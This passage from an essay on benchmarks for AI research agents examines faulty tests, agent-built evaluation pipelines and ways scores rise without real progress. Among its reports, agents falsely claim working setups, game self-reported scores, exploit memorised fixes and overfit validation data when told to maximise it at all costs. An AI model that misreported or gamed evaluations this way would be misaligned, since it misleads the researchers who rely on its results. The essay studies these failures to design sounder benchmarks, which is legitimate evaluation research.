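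Some tests have the opposite fault and accept bad code. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of the passing solutions were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that stricter tests for the same benchmark rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, or about 20%. That figure depends on the quality of the new tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the developers' own fix.

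*SWE-ABS* also assumes that any correct solution must pass the developers' tests. The `get_annotation` problem is a counterexample, so stricter tests can't repair every task. Some need looser tests or a better description.

How often these faults occur seems to depend on how the makers built the tasks. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, wrote a program that looks for tests relying on names or file paths that an agent can't infer. In SWE-Milestone, 25 of 98 tasks had at least one such test. Parts of the code that depended on a hidden name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that didn't. Across four other benchmarks, the fault affected a third or more of the tasks where descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summary, but was almost absent where the makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. The extra 120,000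 tasks from Badertdinov and colleagues also have machine-written descriptions, so they may be at risk, although it isn't clear from Ding's abstract whether the four benchmarks include similar tasks.

Some comparisons remain useful despite the faults. Ding found that removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents on SWE-Milestone essentially unchanged, although scores within individual repositories shifted. OpenAI notes that models can now check for faults by inspecting descriptions, tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be impractical. Its agents were a little more lenient than the engineers, but "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task.

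### Why a test transfers more easily than a training metric

When a task is built from a bug that developers have already fixed, a program can run the tests before and after the fix. The change from fail to pass shows that the task is solvable and that the tests can detect a solution. A research repository contains a method and its score, but usually no proof that a better method exists within the task's limits. Its evaluator can only confirm the baseline, so the benchmark's makers have to judge for themselves whether there is room for improvement.

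Tests are also easier to repeat than training runs. Badertdinov and colleagues could require identical results from three runs because most tests behave the same way every time. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the data and the network's starting weights, so the same code gives slightly different accuracies. The same rule would therefore discard most machine-learning tasks. Benchmark makers have to measure the variation and decide how large a gain must be to count, which takes more runs and more judgement.

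Those runs are slow. In DeltaML-Bench, repeating the baseline three times for all 48 methods could take almost 3,500 hours on a graphics processor. The slowness is probably why Moukpe and colleagues settled for checking that training starts. A project's tests, by contrast, often finish in minutes on an ordinary processor, so a pipeline can try hundreds of thousands of candidates and discard most of them.

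A pass also means roughly the same thing in every project, so a benchmark can report the share of problems solved, without the scales and side constraints that training metrics need.

Software repair also separates the agent's work from the evaluator more cleanly, because the benchmark can keep the tests hidden and add them after the agent has finished. A research evaluator has to load the agent's model, and it often shares code with the training program, such as the functions that prepare the data. The agent normally needs to see that code. The benchmark's developers can make the files read-only and hide the test data, but they still have to find every place where a change to the training code could affect the measurement.

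Research tasks have one advantage over bug fixes, which is that a task like "improve this method" has no single answer to memorise. A bug is easy to turn into a task because its solution is known, but that solution is also public, and models may have memorised it. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a parameter called `edit_only` had appeared in version 4.1, which helped it pass tests that required the name even though the task description didn't give it. An agent on a research task may still remember a better method from a later paper, but its score goes up only if it makes that method work in the repository and within the budget.

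## Can AI agents build the tasks and their evaluators?

Installing old code, measuring a baseline and writing a scorer are mostly programming jobs, which language-model agents now do fairly well. In 2026, several groups had agents build research tasks from start to finish, including the evaluators. If this works, there is less reason to reuse a repository's own evaluator, because the main reason for doing so is to save human labour.

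### Getting the code to run

Many repositories fail at installation, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEnvBench*, tested agents on that step alone. They picked 44 machine-learning repositories from 2024 or later, nearly all of which can run on a graphics processor. The agent starts in an almost empty Linux container with drivers for two graphics processors but no deep-learning software. It may run commands and add files, but it may not change the repository's own code. After it finishes, hidden checks of increasing difficulty test whether:

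- the packages that the code imports are present
- the main program runs on an ordinary processor
- the deep-learning software can find the graphics processor
- the program can compute on one graphics processor
- the program can run on several graphics processors at once.

The agents succeeded far less often when their setups had to run a real program. The best of the four passed the last check on only 37.5% of the repositories that support it. Wang and colleagues trace most failures to missing packages and incompatible versions. For example, a copy of PyTorch built for the wrong version of the graphics software may import normally and then crash at the first calculation.

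FML-bench and DeltaML-Bench need only one graphics processor, so 37.5% is probably too pessimistic for tasks like theirs. Specialised agents also do better. EnvAgent (November 2026) built 43.5 of 54 environments (81%), while general coding agents built 23.5. False reports of success are a harder problem for automation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some agents reported a working setup that then failed the hidden check, so a pipeline needs to check independently that the code runs.

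These agents had to get existing code to work, but an agent that builds a benchmark task can instead reimplement the method from the paper's description.

### From 124,816 papers to 1,000 tasks

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research tasks that agents built from papers. No person reviewed the tasks.

They started with 124,816 AI papers from January 2025 to March 2026. A language model, MiniMax M2.7, read the opening of each paper and rated its quality out of 100. Papers with at least 75 points went on to a closer analysis, which 21,354 of them completed. Lu and colleagues then kept papers that propose a method and test it with measurable results, and dropped those that were impractical to reproduce. That left 8,987 papers, which they ranked by:

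usefulness = √(quality ÷ 10 × (1 − difficulty ÷ 10))

The same language model rated each paper's quality and difficulty of reproduction out of 10. An excellent paper that is very hard to reproduce (quality 9, difficulty 8) scores √(0.9 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.42. A middling paper that is fairly easy to reproduce (quality 5, difficulty 3) ranks higher, with √(0.5 × (1 − 0.3)) ≈ 0.59. Like the filters for DeltaML-Bench, this ranking favours research that takes little compute to run. The final 1,000 papers also had to cover 18 subject areas.

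Each paper then went through nine rounds of work in a shared folder, with agents in four roles:

- Reproducers (three rounds) get the paper's method to run and support its main claim. They use the original code if it is available and write their own if not. They may shrink the model, the data or the training time, but they may not change the procedure.
- Designers (three rounds) write the problem statement and the rules, choose the metrics, and create a visible and a hidden evaluation set.
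- A packager (one round) makes sure that a fresh copy of the folder can download its data, install its software and run on another machine.
- Verifiers (two rounds) compare the scores with the logs, check the code and look for hints of the paper's method in the problem statement.

Every agent first audits the previous agent's claims. If the evidence doesn't support them, the work goes back to an earlier round. The agents run on GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM models in rotation, so that one model may catch another's mistakes. A separate program limits their computing budget.

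In Scientist World, the agents that build the tasks write a new evaluator for each paper instead of relying on a native one. The evaluator must work for methods nobody has thought of yet, so it reads only a method's output, such as a file of predictions, and not its code. A task fails this requirement if deleting the folder with the paper's method would change how the evaluator scores other methods. Because the evaluator is separate from the method, each task can also have two versions. In *improve* mode, the agent being tested starts from the reproduced method, as in FML-bench. In *innovate* mode, the method folder is empty and the agent has to design a method from the problem statement.

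One task comes from a paper that replaces layer normalization with a simpler operation. Layer normalization is a standard component that keeps the values inside a neural network in a steady range. The original experiments trained large image classifiers for 300 passes through the data. The agents that built the task reduced this to a small classifier and 50 kinds of image. An agent attempting the task must raise accuracy to score, and it can't use a larger model, extra data or pretrained weights.

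The designer alternated images of each kind between the visible and hidden sets, and noted that this is only a moderate test because both sets contain the same kinds of image. An earlier agent had written an evaluator that loaded the saved weights of the paper's model, so it could not have scored any other method. A verifier found the error and rewrote the evaluator to score files of predictions.

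### What the agents' work cost

| | Median per paper | Total for 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on graphics processors | 0.4 | 2,286 |
| Hours on ordinary processors | 6 | 28,338 |
| Agent turns | 730 | 947,056 |
| Tokens read | 28 million | 51 billion |
| Tokens written | 163,000 | 231 million |

Building all 1,000 tasks took about a quarter of the GPU hours that Zou and colleagues used to run six agents on the 18 tasks in the May version of FML-bench.

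Most of the expense is probably in the tokens. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2026), a benchmark built from papers in Nature-family journals, gives a price for a similar amount of work. In one attempt at a task, Claude Opus 4.7 read 24 million tokens and wrote 179,000, which cost about $22. At that rate, the median task in Scientist World would cost about $25 to build, possibly less because some of the models in the rotation are cheaper. One rubric for PaperBench might cost $5,000 in engineers' time, which is far more even considering that a rubric covers a whole paper and these evaluators cover a few experiments.

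Lu and colleagues also had a high yield. They chose 1,000 papers and released 1,000 tasks, so every build eventually succeeded unless they replaced some papers along the way. Moukpe and colleagues kept one in eight repositories for DeltaML-Bench. Unlike a person with 20 minutes per repository, Lu's agents could rewrite broken code, shrink an experiment that was too large and keep trying for hundreds of turns.

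Lu and colleagues report four measures of quality:

- In 99% of tasks, the reproduced method's results fall within a margin of the published ones.
- In 82%, the reproduced method beats the paper's own baselines.
- In 37%, a later check sent the work back at least once.
- In 100%, a verifier that had not built the task approved it.

Some of these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Approval was a condition of release, so the approval rate had to be 100%. The 99% depends on the margin, which Lu and colleagues call small but don't quantify. Their automatic validator is lenient. It accepts a result if it has the right sign, differs from the published value by less than a factor of two and, for metrics with a fixed range, is within 0.3 of it. For example, if a paper reported an accuracy of 0.80, a reproduction with 0.55 would pass.

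The leniency makes sense because a smaller experiment will give different numbers, and an agent that had to match the published ones might copy them. But the leniency also means that the "human" result in a task can be much worse than the one in the paper.

The 82% figure covers every task, including those from papers with no baseline the agents could rebuild. Those tasks may be sound, but nobody has shown that their evaluators can distinguish a good method from a simple one.

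### A score defined by other AI models

Lu and colleagues call their score Frontier-Normalized Improvement, or FNI. For each paper:

FNI = 100 × sum over metrics of (w × d) ÷ (s × b)

The variable d is the gain over the reproduced method on one metric, with the sign flipped if lower is better. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of the gains that a fixed group of AI models made on the same metric, removes the metric's units. The weight w depends on how central the builders considered the metric, and it is higher if the models' results differ widely. The factor b rescales the scores so that the group's average on each paper, ignoring minus signs, is 100.

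With a single metric, s cancels out:

FNI = 100 × the agent's gain ÷ the average size of the group's gains and losses

Suppose the group has three models, which change a classifier's accuracy by +2, +4 and −3 percentage points. The average size of these changes is 3 points, so the models score 67, 133 and −100. Changes of +0.2, +0.4 and −0.3 points on another paper would give the same scores. FNI therefore gives each paper a similar influence on the average, but it doesn't show whether an improvement was large or trivial.

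A model scores zero if it matches the reproduced human method, and its distance from zero depends on what other AI models achieved. Lu and colleagues write that a model that matches the group scores about 100, but this is true only if nearly all of the group's models improve on the paper. In the example above, the group's average score is 33.

New models don't change old scores because the group is fixed. Zhang and colleagues' scale for MLRC-Bench is easier to interpret because a score of 100 matches the best human entry, but most papers can't provide a human entry other than their own method.

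### Do agents beat the human method 74% of the time?

Lu and colleagues tested 16 language models, each in a coding scaffold. The agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts in improve mode and 74% in innovate mode. Claude Fable 5 was best at improving methods, and Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 were the top two at designing new ones. The rankings in the two modes were only loosely related, so improving a method and designing one from scratch may be somewhat different skills.

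Lu and colleagues overstate the paper's headline result, the 74%, when they describe it as surpassing human researchers. The agents attempted only ten of the 1,000 tasks, chosen because they need little computation. They also competed against other agents' reproductions of the human methods, often in a smaller experiment than the one the researchers had designed the methods for. A method tuned for a large model may work poorly on a small one, which can give an advantage to an agent that works only on the small one.

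Each attempt could use 30 hours on GPUs, while the median build took 0.4 hours. Lu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the computation an attempt used and its score, which is evidence against the idea that the best agents won by using more computation. This finding doesn't show how well the reproduced methods would have done if they had also had 30 hours of tuning.

Any gain above zero also counts as beating the paper. An agent in improve mode that merely retrained the original method with a different random seed would beat the paper about half the time, so the baseline for the 84% is about 50%, not zero.

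*NatureBench* uses a stricter reference, the score published in the original paper. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 agents, matched or beat that score on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by more than 10% on only 17.8%. Across the ten agents analysed in detail, 32.2% of attempts matched or beat the published result, compared with 74% and 84% in Scientist World. The *NatureBench* rate was lower even though its agents could submit as often as they liked and see their exact test scores each time.

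*NatureBench* also differs in that it covers the natural sciences, gives agents four hours, and includes older models. The choice of reference probably explains a good part of the gap, but measuring how much would require testing the same agents on the same papers.

Results on the hidden evaluation sets indicate that most of the gains Lu and colleagues report were not just overfitting to the visible set. Only 8% of attempts in improve mode and 5% in innovate mode gained on the visible set but lost on the hidden one. However, the leaderboard averages the two sets, so half of each model's score still comes from data it could test against while it worked.

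### Pipelines with people in them

*NatureBench* shows what can go wrong with a task that has passed its automatic checks. Agents carried out each stage of construction, and people confirmed the most important corrections:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers from ten journals | about 5,500 |
| Research articles | about 2,500 |
| Suitable problem, metric and data | about 200 |
| Data downloaded and verified | about 180 |
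| Task built and checked | about 160 |
| Trial runs and human review | 90 |

The 36 checks on the 160 tasks were fairly thorough. They included running a simple solver through the whole task, testing whether the evaluator gave correct answers a near-perfect score, and testing whether it rejected malformed answers.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt every task. The attempts showed that in some tasks, the input gave away the answer. In others, a fixed formula could produce the answer from the input, so there was nothing to learn. In still others, the evaluator didn't match the task description. Next, the team gave two agents the original papers and asked them to reproduce the methods. If a faithful reproduction got a strange score, the task might be at fault. After people reviewed these runs, the team dropped 45 tasks and repaired 17.

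Altogether, about 70 of the 160 tasks (roughly 44%) failed after passing the automatic checks. That rate shouldn't be applied to Scientist World, because its builders had to run each paper's method before they could finish a task, whereas reproduction came much later in the *NatureBench* pipeline. But the failures show that a task can be complete, consistent and runnable and still measure the wrong thing.

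At least one of the two agents reproduced the published result on 35 of the final 90 tasks. The team attributes most of the failures to limited computing time and the agents' own shortcomings, which is plausible. But for the other 55 tasks, the runs did not confirm that the published method can reach its published score under the benchmark's conditions.

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, bring in people earlier. Their tasks come from scientific software, such as programs that simulate oceans or plasmas. Domain experts decide which parts of a program make a sensible task and what counts as a correct result, and agents help to build the rest. Many checks accept a number if:

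|new result − reference| ≤ a + ρ × |reference|

The constants a and ρ set the absolute and relative tolerance. If the reference is 100, a is 0.01 and ρ is 0.001, any result within 0.11 of the reference passes. To choose the tolerance, the experts look at how much a tiny change to the input affects the output and read the source code to work out why. Where no tolerance would allow for normal variation and still catch a real fault, the check compares quantities such as averages or conserved energy instead.

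This is slow work, but the experts' decisions can be reused for many tasks. Geng and colleagues got 2,812 tasks from 64 environments, or about 44 from each. In almost all of them, the agent has to repair code that the pipeline deliberately broke (2,515) or rewrite a missing part (295). Like other software repairs, these tasks have a known solution. It is unclear how far this approach would help with research problems, because a task that requires a better method has no known solution.

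Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their system spreads expert work over more tasks but doesn't remove it, and that tasks from the same code aren't independent tests. No one has yet done an independent audit or tested the checks by deliberately trying to cheat them.

At the opposite extreme, *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) generates tasks without starting from a paper or repository. GPT-5 suggests a topic, finds a public dataset, and writes the task description, a baseline and an evaluator. It then attempts the task. If the attempt runs without an error and produces a finite score, the task is accepted. Otherwise, GPT-5 repairs the code or starts again, up to a limit.

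This process produced 555 tasks from 1,000 topics. GPT-5 later made up to 256 attempts at each one. It beat the baseline at least once on 360 tasks, produced valid solutions that never beat it on 123, and never produced a valid solution on 72. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks cover a good range of difficulty. Some of the 72 may be very hard and others may be broken, but these results don't show which are which.

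This may not matter much for their purpose, which is to train smaller models on GPT-5's attempts at the tasks. The filter that worked best kept only attempts that beat the baseline, so a task that nobody can solve adds no training data. Training improved the 14-billion-parameter model's average normalized score on MLAgentBench from 0.126 to 0.420, although results varied a lot between runs. The gains on another benchmark, MLGym, were between 5.7% and 9.1%, depending on model size.

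Scientist World can also serve as training material. Lu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, using records of earlier attempts and their scores. A stronger model then implemented its ideas for ten new papers, one idea per paper. The median FNI was 41 before training and 106 after it. The test is small, but it suggests that the scores carry some information about which ideas work.

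| Collection | Source | Who decides that a task is sound | Tasks | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist World | AI papers | agents and an automatic validator | 1,000 | Lu and colleagues |
| NatureBench | natural-science papers | agents, then people after trial runs | 90 | *NatureBench* |
| ScienceIDE | scientific software | experts set the criteria, programs apply them | 2,812 | Geng and colleagues |
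| ML-AutoResearch | topics from GPT-5 | one run with a finite score | 555 | Cai and colleagues |

### Checking becomes the expensive part

Zou and colleagues criticized MLAgentBench on the grounds that a benchmark can't grow if each task needs its own evaluator. This objection was stronger when people had to write the code. Scientist World has a separate evaluator for each of its 1,000 tasks, and Lu and colleagues estimate that about 1,500 suitable new papers appear every month.

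A cheap evaluator is only useful if it is correct. An average task in Scientist World has 59 files, 3,800 lines of code and 32 metrics. If a researcher could check one task in two hours, checking all 1,000 would take about a year of full-time work and cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. Building them cost roughly $50,000, assuming Opus 4.7 token prices and $2 an hour for GPUs. Two hours is optimistic, because OpenAI had at least six engineers look at each problem in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, and those problems were much smaller.

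Agents reduce the cost of setup and the evaluator to about $50 per task on average, which leaves human checking, at $200 or more, as the largest construction cost. If people do the checking, the benchmark can grow only as fast as they can work. *NatureBench* fits this pattern, with the fewest tasks of the four collections and the most human review of finished tasks, but its strict requirements for papers and data removed far more candidates than the review did.

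Reusing a native evaluator may now save only part of that $50, but it could save a lot of checking if other researchers have already used the code for years and found its bugs. That is true of DomainBed's evaluator, but not of the evaluation script from a paper that nobody has followed up. Choices made in building the benchmark still need checking, as the mistake about PrivacyMeter's metric in the first version of FML-bench shows.

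### When the checkers share the builders' mistakes

Lu and colleagues avoid the bottleneck by having agents do the checking too. However, the agents that build a task, those that verify it and those that later attempt it may all make the same mistakes.

Two verifiers that each miss 20% of a builder's errors would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they always missed the same errors. Language models learn from much the same text, so their misses are likely to overlap partially, which would put the real figure somewhere in between. The remaining errors would also be the kind that are hard for models to detect, such as a plausible metric that a specialist would know to be misleading.

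If the tested agents share the builders' misunderstanding of a problem, they may do well on a faulty task, while a researcher who understood the problem properly might score worse. Models from the builders' families could also have an advantage. GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM models both built the tasks and were tested on them, while Kimi, DeepSeek and MiMo models were only tested.

Rotating the model families is one answer to this. Later agents do find errors, since 37% of tasks went back to an earlier round, but that figure doesn't show how many errors they missed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro offers some indirect evidence, since agents working with a researcher flagged about four fifths as many broken tasks as human engineers did. That is encouraging for software tests, where correct behaviour is usually clear, but research metrics may be harder to check.

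Hidden evaluation sets can show when an agent has tuned its method to the visible data, but they usually won't reveal a faulty metric. The same designer writes both sets, so a metric that is wrong in one will usually be wrong in the other, and a method that exploits the error will do well on both.

Reproducing published numbers is a better safeguard because the numbers come from outside the pipeline. An evaluator that used the wrong data or reversed a metric would probably give a result far from the published one. But a validator that accepts differences of almost a factor of two will miss many smaller errors. Reproduction also tests the evaluator on only one method. An evaluator can score the paper's method correctly and still give too much credit to a shortcut that the original researchers would never have tried.

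People could estimate the remaining error rate by checking a random sample of tasks. If specialists examined 100 random tasks from Scientist World and found no serious faults, the true rate would probably be below 3%. At two hours per task, this would take 200 hours. The sample wouldn't identify the faulty tasks among the other 900, but it would show whether a collection that no person has reviewed is good enough for a benchmark or only for training.

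## Can a score rise without research progress?

An evaluator can compute its metric correctly and still give a high score to an agent that hasn't found a better method. The agent may have had a lucky run, satisfied the metric with an empty solution, faked its results or reused a known method. In most repositories, the researchers who wrote the evaluation code wanted to know whether their own method worked, so they had little reason to guard against any of this. An agent that runs 100 experiments to raise one number is much more likely to exploit weaknesses in that code.

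### Choosing the winner on the test set

In the first version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues gave each agent three rounds of up to 100 steps and reported the best result on the test set. This makes scores look too good even if the agent achieves nothing. Suppose an agent writes three versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and every measurement comes out at either 49% or 51% with equal probability. A single measurement is right on average. The best of three is 51% unless all three come out low, which happens one time in eight:

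expected best score = 7/8 × 51% + 1/8 × 49% = 50.75%

The bias grows with the number of attempts. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 21 measurements is about 1.9 points too high on average, and the best of 300 is about 2.9 points too high. Claude Code averaged about seven steps per round and The AI Scientist completed all 100, so the rule probably favoured The AI Scientist a little, regardless of the quality of either agent's ideas.

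The agents could also use test-set results to choose their changes. Their stated goal in the representation learning task was to raise accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, and Claude Code had instructions to read each result before planning the next change. An agent that works this way may keep changes that happen to suit those images.

The May 2026 version keeps the test data for one final evaluation per run, but Zou and colleagues also calculated what each agent would have scored if they had picked the best of its three runs on the test set. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much this part of the old rule matters. (AIRA, which the table includes, is another agent that searches a tree of code versions.)

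| Agent | Average of three runs | Best of three on the test set | Validation–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, second version | 0.193 | 0.245 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.239 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.235 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.190 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 0.132 | 0.149 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.180 | 0.040 |

Picking the best run raises the scores by 13% to 36%. Some of that gain is real, since one run may find a better method than another. The ranking of the agents hardly changes, but a reader who took the middle column as an agent's usual performance would overestimate it by about a quarter.

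The last column is the average absolute difference between the normalized improvements on the validation and test data. The differences are small, but they amount to between 13% and 30% of each agent's average score because the improvements are small too. Since they are absolute, they don't show how often the validation score was higher. They also understate some failures, because a result below the baseline counts as zero. An agent that gains 0.05 on the validation data and loses 0.10 on the test data has a gap of 0.05, not 0.15.

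The gap matters most where improvements are rare. On the nine tasks where the agents' changes least often helped, Autoresearch improved on the baseline by 0.035 on average, with a gap of 0.023, the largest of the six agents. This may be because it keeps every change that raises the validation score, but the figures don't prove it.

### How much does a reused validation set mislead?

Selecting code by its validation score doesn't always find the best code. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench in which picking the final entry by its test score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that makes several independent attempts at a contest. The agent's average percentile was 64.2 when it chose its entry by validation score and 71.0 when the researchers chose the entry with the best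 test score.

Bad selection accounts for only part of each difference. The entry with the best test score also benefits from luck on the test set, as in the example with the three programs, so part of the 6.8-point difference would disappear on fresh data.

A score can also rise because of how agents validate their work. In MLE-bench, agents usually have to make their own validation set, and a bug in the code that does this can inflate the score. *AIRA_2* also lists agents gaming the scores they report themselves, and repeated use of the same validation data for both search and final selection. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* describes one remedy in which the scaffold splits the data and hides the validation answers from the agent. Another puts strict rules about validation in the prompt. The rules alone slightly improved the entries the agent chose, but lowered the best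 score among all its attempts.

Repeated use of validation data may do less harm than one would expect. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus search for good models on eight datasets. The agents never saw a third set of data, separate from the training and validation data. A second agent then tried to match each result from scratch, using the training data and a description of the strategy of at most 32 or 64 tokens. It had no access to the validation data or the first agent's code. The short descriptions were largely enough for it to match the results. A 32-token strategy can't contain much information about particular validation examples, so most of the gains were probably real.

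They also replaced the validation score with a single bit, which told the agent only whether its latest model was the best so far. The agents did as well as with full scores, or better. Limited feedback also allows a guarantee. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy of each new best model is within this distance of its true accuracy:

margin = √(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

Here, n is the number of validation examples, N is the number of different feedback sequences that could have led to the model, and δ is that model's share of the 5% risk of error. With 5,000 examples and at most 50 submissions, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model. For the seventh model in a row to set a record, N is about 14 million, but the margin grows to only 4.7 points. A benchmark could adopt this kind of feedback without rewriting any task's evaluator, but many of the gains on FML-bench are smaller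 than 4.7 points.

The result was very different when the agents could open the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. So keeping the validation examples out of the agent's workspace is probably a more important safeguard than limiting how many times it sees a score.

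Separate test data can't correct for luck in training. A network that starts from unusually good random weights may beat the baseline on any data, even though the method that produced it is no better. Checking for this requires retraining the winning code with several new random seeds. The May framework removes the agents' own averaging over seeds, and the three runs per task don't make up for this, because each run ends with different code.

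### What 50% means on the coloured digits

The coloured-digit task shows how much the meaning of a score depends on what an empty solution would get. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the dataset, in which colour is a misleading clue. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of the other and only 10% of the test set.

A network that follows colour therefore gets 80% and 90% right in training and 10% right in the test. One that recognises every digit perfectly and ignores colour gets 75% right everywhere, because of the deliberately wrong labels. Putting published results next to these reference points makes them much easier to judge:

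| Method | Test accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Follow colour alone | 10% | follows from the construction |
| ERM | 17.1% | *Invariant Risk Minimization* |
| ERM, FML-bench baseline in 2025 | 22.5% | Zou and colleagues |
| ERM, FML-bench baseline in May 2026 | 28.7% | Zou and colleagues |
| Give every image the same answer | about 50% | follows from the construction |
| Best agents in 2025 | 50.4% | Zou and colleagues |
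| Best agent's average in May 2026 | 53.2% | Zou and colleagues |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.9% | *Invariant Risk Minimization* |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.0% | *Invariant Risk Minimization* |
| Best single run in May 2026 | 74.1% | Zou and colleagues |
| Recognise every digit and ignore colour | 75% | follows from the construction |
| Follow colour, with the rule reversed | 90% | follows from the construction |

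In the first version of FML-bench, the score rose from 0.2254 to 0.5036, which is only the level of a coin toss. The AI Scientist on GPT-5 finished with exactly this score after 100 steps, and Claude Code did so after three. Networks that had learned different things would rarely match to four decimal places. Most likely, both agents produced networks that had stopped using the image and gave one fixed answer, which would result in the same score every time.

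Other explanations are possible. A network that follows colour on 38% of the images and shape on the rest would also score about 50% (0.38 × 10% + 0.62 × 75%), and it would have made real progress. Accuracy alone can't separate the two cases, but counting how often the network answers "low" and "high" would, and it would take seconds.

The May results have the same problem on a smaller scale. A network that always gives the same answer would have a normalized improvement of 0.213 on this task (0.50 − 0.287). It would rank behind three agents, which averaged between 0.231 and 0.245, and ahead of the other three. Its score would also exceed the best agent's average over all 18 tasks, which was 0.193.

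The best single run scored 74.1%, so it can't be an empty solution of this kind. But that is close to what ordinary training achieves on greyscale images, and an agent can remove the colour with a line or two of code. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, rules out too much use of prior knowledge on artificial datasets like this one, because everybody knows in advance which feature misleads the network. The task descriptions in FML-bench contain no such rule, so an agent that deleted the colour would solve the task as written without learning anything about how to find a misleading feature that nobody has pointed out.

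A score above 75% would be even stranger, because a network can exceed that limit only by using the reversed colours. Code that learned to follow colour and then inverted its answers would score 90%, but it would do worse than chance on any dataset where the colours aren't reversed.

### Selection can look like a better method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each method with 20 random combinations of settings and compared several ways of picking the best one. On these images, ERM's test accuracy was 10.0% when they picked using images like the training ones and 30.0% when they used images like the test ones. This 20-point gain from selection alone is comparable to the 24.5 points that the best agent in May gained on average.

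The choice matters even more for other methods. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training set, scored 10.1% with the first kind of selection and 65.2% with the second. All nine methods in the original DomainBed scored between 10.0% and 10.5% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected settings on familiar images.

The May agents did far better than 10%, so their validation images probably had reversed colours, like the test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider selecting models on such images a valid way to benchmark a method. They reported such results only with a warning label and a limit of 20 queries per method, partly because unrestricted access would let someone train on images of this kind.

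Good results on the coloured digits are also weak evidence of generalization on other datasets. When settings are chosen using images like the test images, IRM beats ERM by 11.7 points on the coloured digits, averaged over the three possible test sets. But it trails ERM by 2.5 points on the photographs and drawings in PACS, 1.8 points on camera-trap pictures of animals, and 5.6 points on DomainNet, the largest dataset. Under the same selection rule, no method beat ERM's average across all seven datasets by more than one point.

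FML-bench shows a similar contrast. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, the six agents' average gains over ERM were only 0.005 to 0.014. The baseline also needs care, because Zou and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.863 for ERM, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report about 0.675 with the same dataset and size of network. The difference may arise because the two averages cover different sets of images.

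Some of these problems have cheap remedies. The makers of a benchmark can run a constant answer and a random one through every evaluator, and publish the scores next to the baseline. Where they know a ceiling, they can rescale the results:

progress = (accuracy − 0.50) ÷ (0.75 − 0.50)

On this scale, the best 2025 result is 1%, the best average in May is 13%, the original result for IRM is 68% and the best single run is 96%. A hidden variant of the task would help to interpret the 96%. The makers could run the same code on digits whose thickness misleads the network while their colour carries no information. A method that finds misleading features should still work, but code that only removes or inverts colour should fail.

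### Fair classifiers that know nothing

The two fairness tasks have metrics with an even simpler empty solution. One uses the average odds difference, which compares how a classifier treats two groups of people, A and B:

average odds difference = ½ × [(false alarms in A − false alarms in B) + (hits in A − hits in B)]

"False alarms" is the share of negative cases that the classifier marks as positive, and "hits" is the share of positive cases it marks correctly. The agent has to reduce the absolute value of this number to zero. The other task uses the demographic parity difference, the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions.

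A classifier that gives everyone the same answer gets a perfect zero on both metrics, and one that decides by coin toss does too, on average. The two parts of the first metric, the average odds difference, can also cancel out. If group A's false-alarm rate is 10 percentage points higher than group B's and its hit rate is 10 points lower, the classifier treats group A worse in both respects, but the average odds difference is still zero.

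In October 2025, the best attempts by five combinations of agent and model reduced the demographic parity difference from 0.147 to between 0.0002 and 0.0149. In May 2026, OpenEvolve and the second version of The AI Scientist both reduced it to 0.000 in all three of their runs.

These results may be sound, because the tasks have side constraints. In October, the agent had to maintain or improve balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. A classifier that gives the same answer for everyone gets all of one kind right and none of the other, so its balanced accuracy is always 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be a much weaker safeguard, because about three quarters of the people in the census data earn no more than $50,000 a year, and a classifier that predicted this for everyone would be right about 75% of the time.

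In the May version, the agent must maintain balanced accuracy on the census task and preserve classification accuracy on the reoffending task. How well such a rule works depends on its tolerance. The privacy task allows 1% either side of the baseline, but the descriptions of the fairness tasks set no limit. The main results tables in both versions list only the fairness metric, so readers can't see how much accuracy the agents gave up to bring it to zero. Listing accuracy next to the fairness metric would show this with no extra work.

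A metric can also include the constraint. The robustness task uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on clean images and resistance to attacks:

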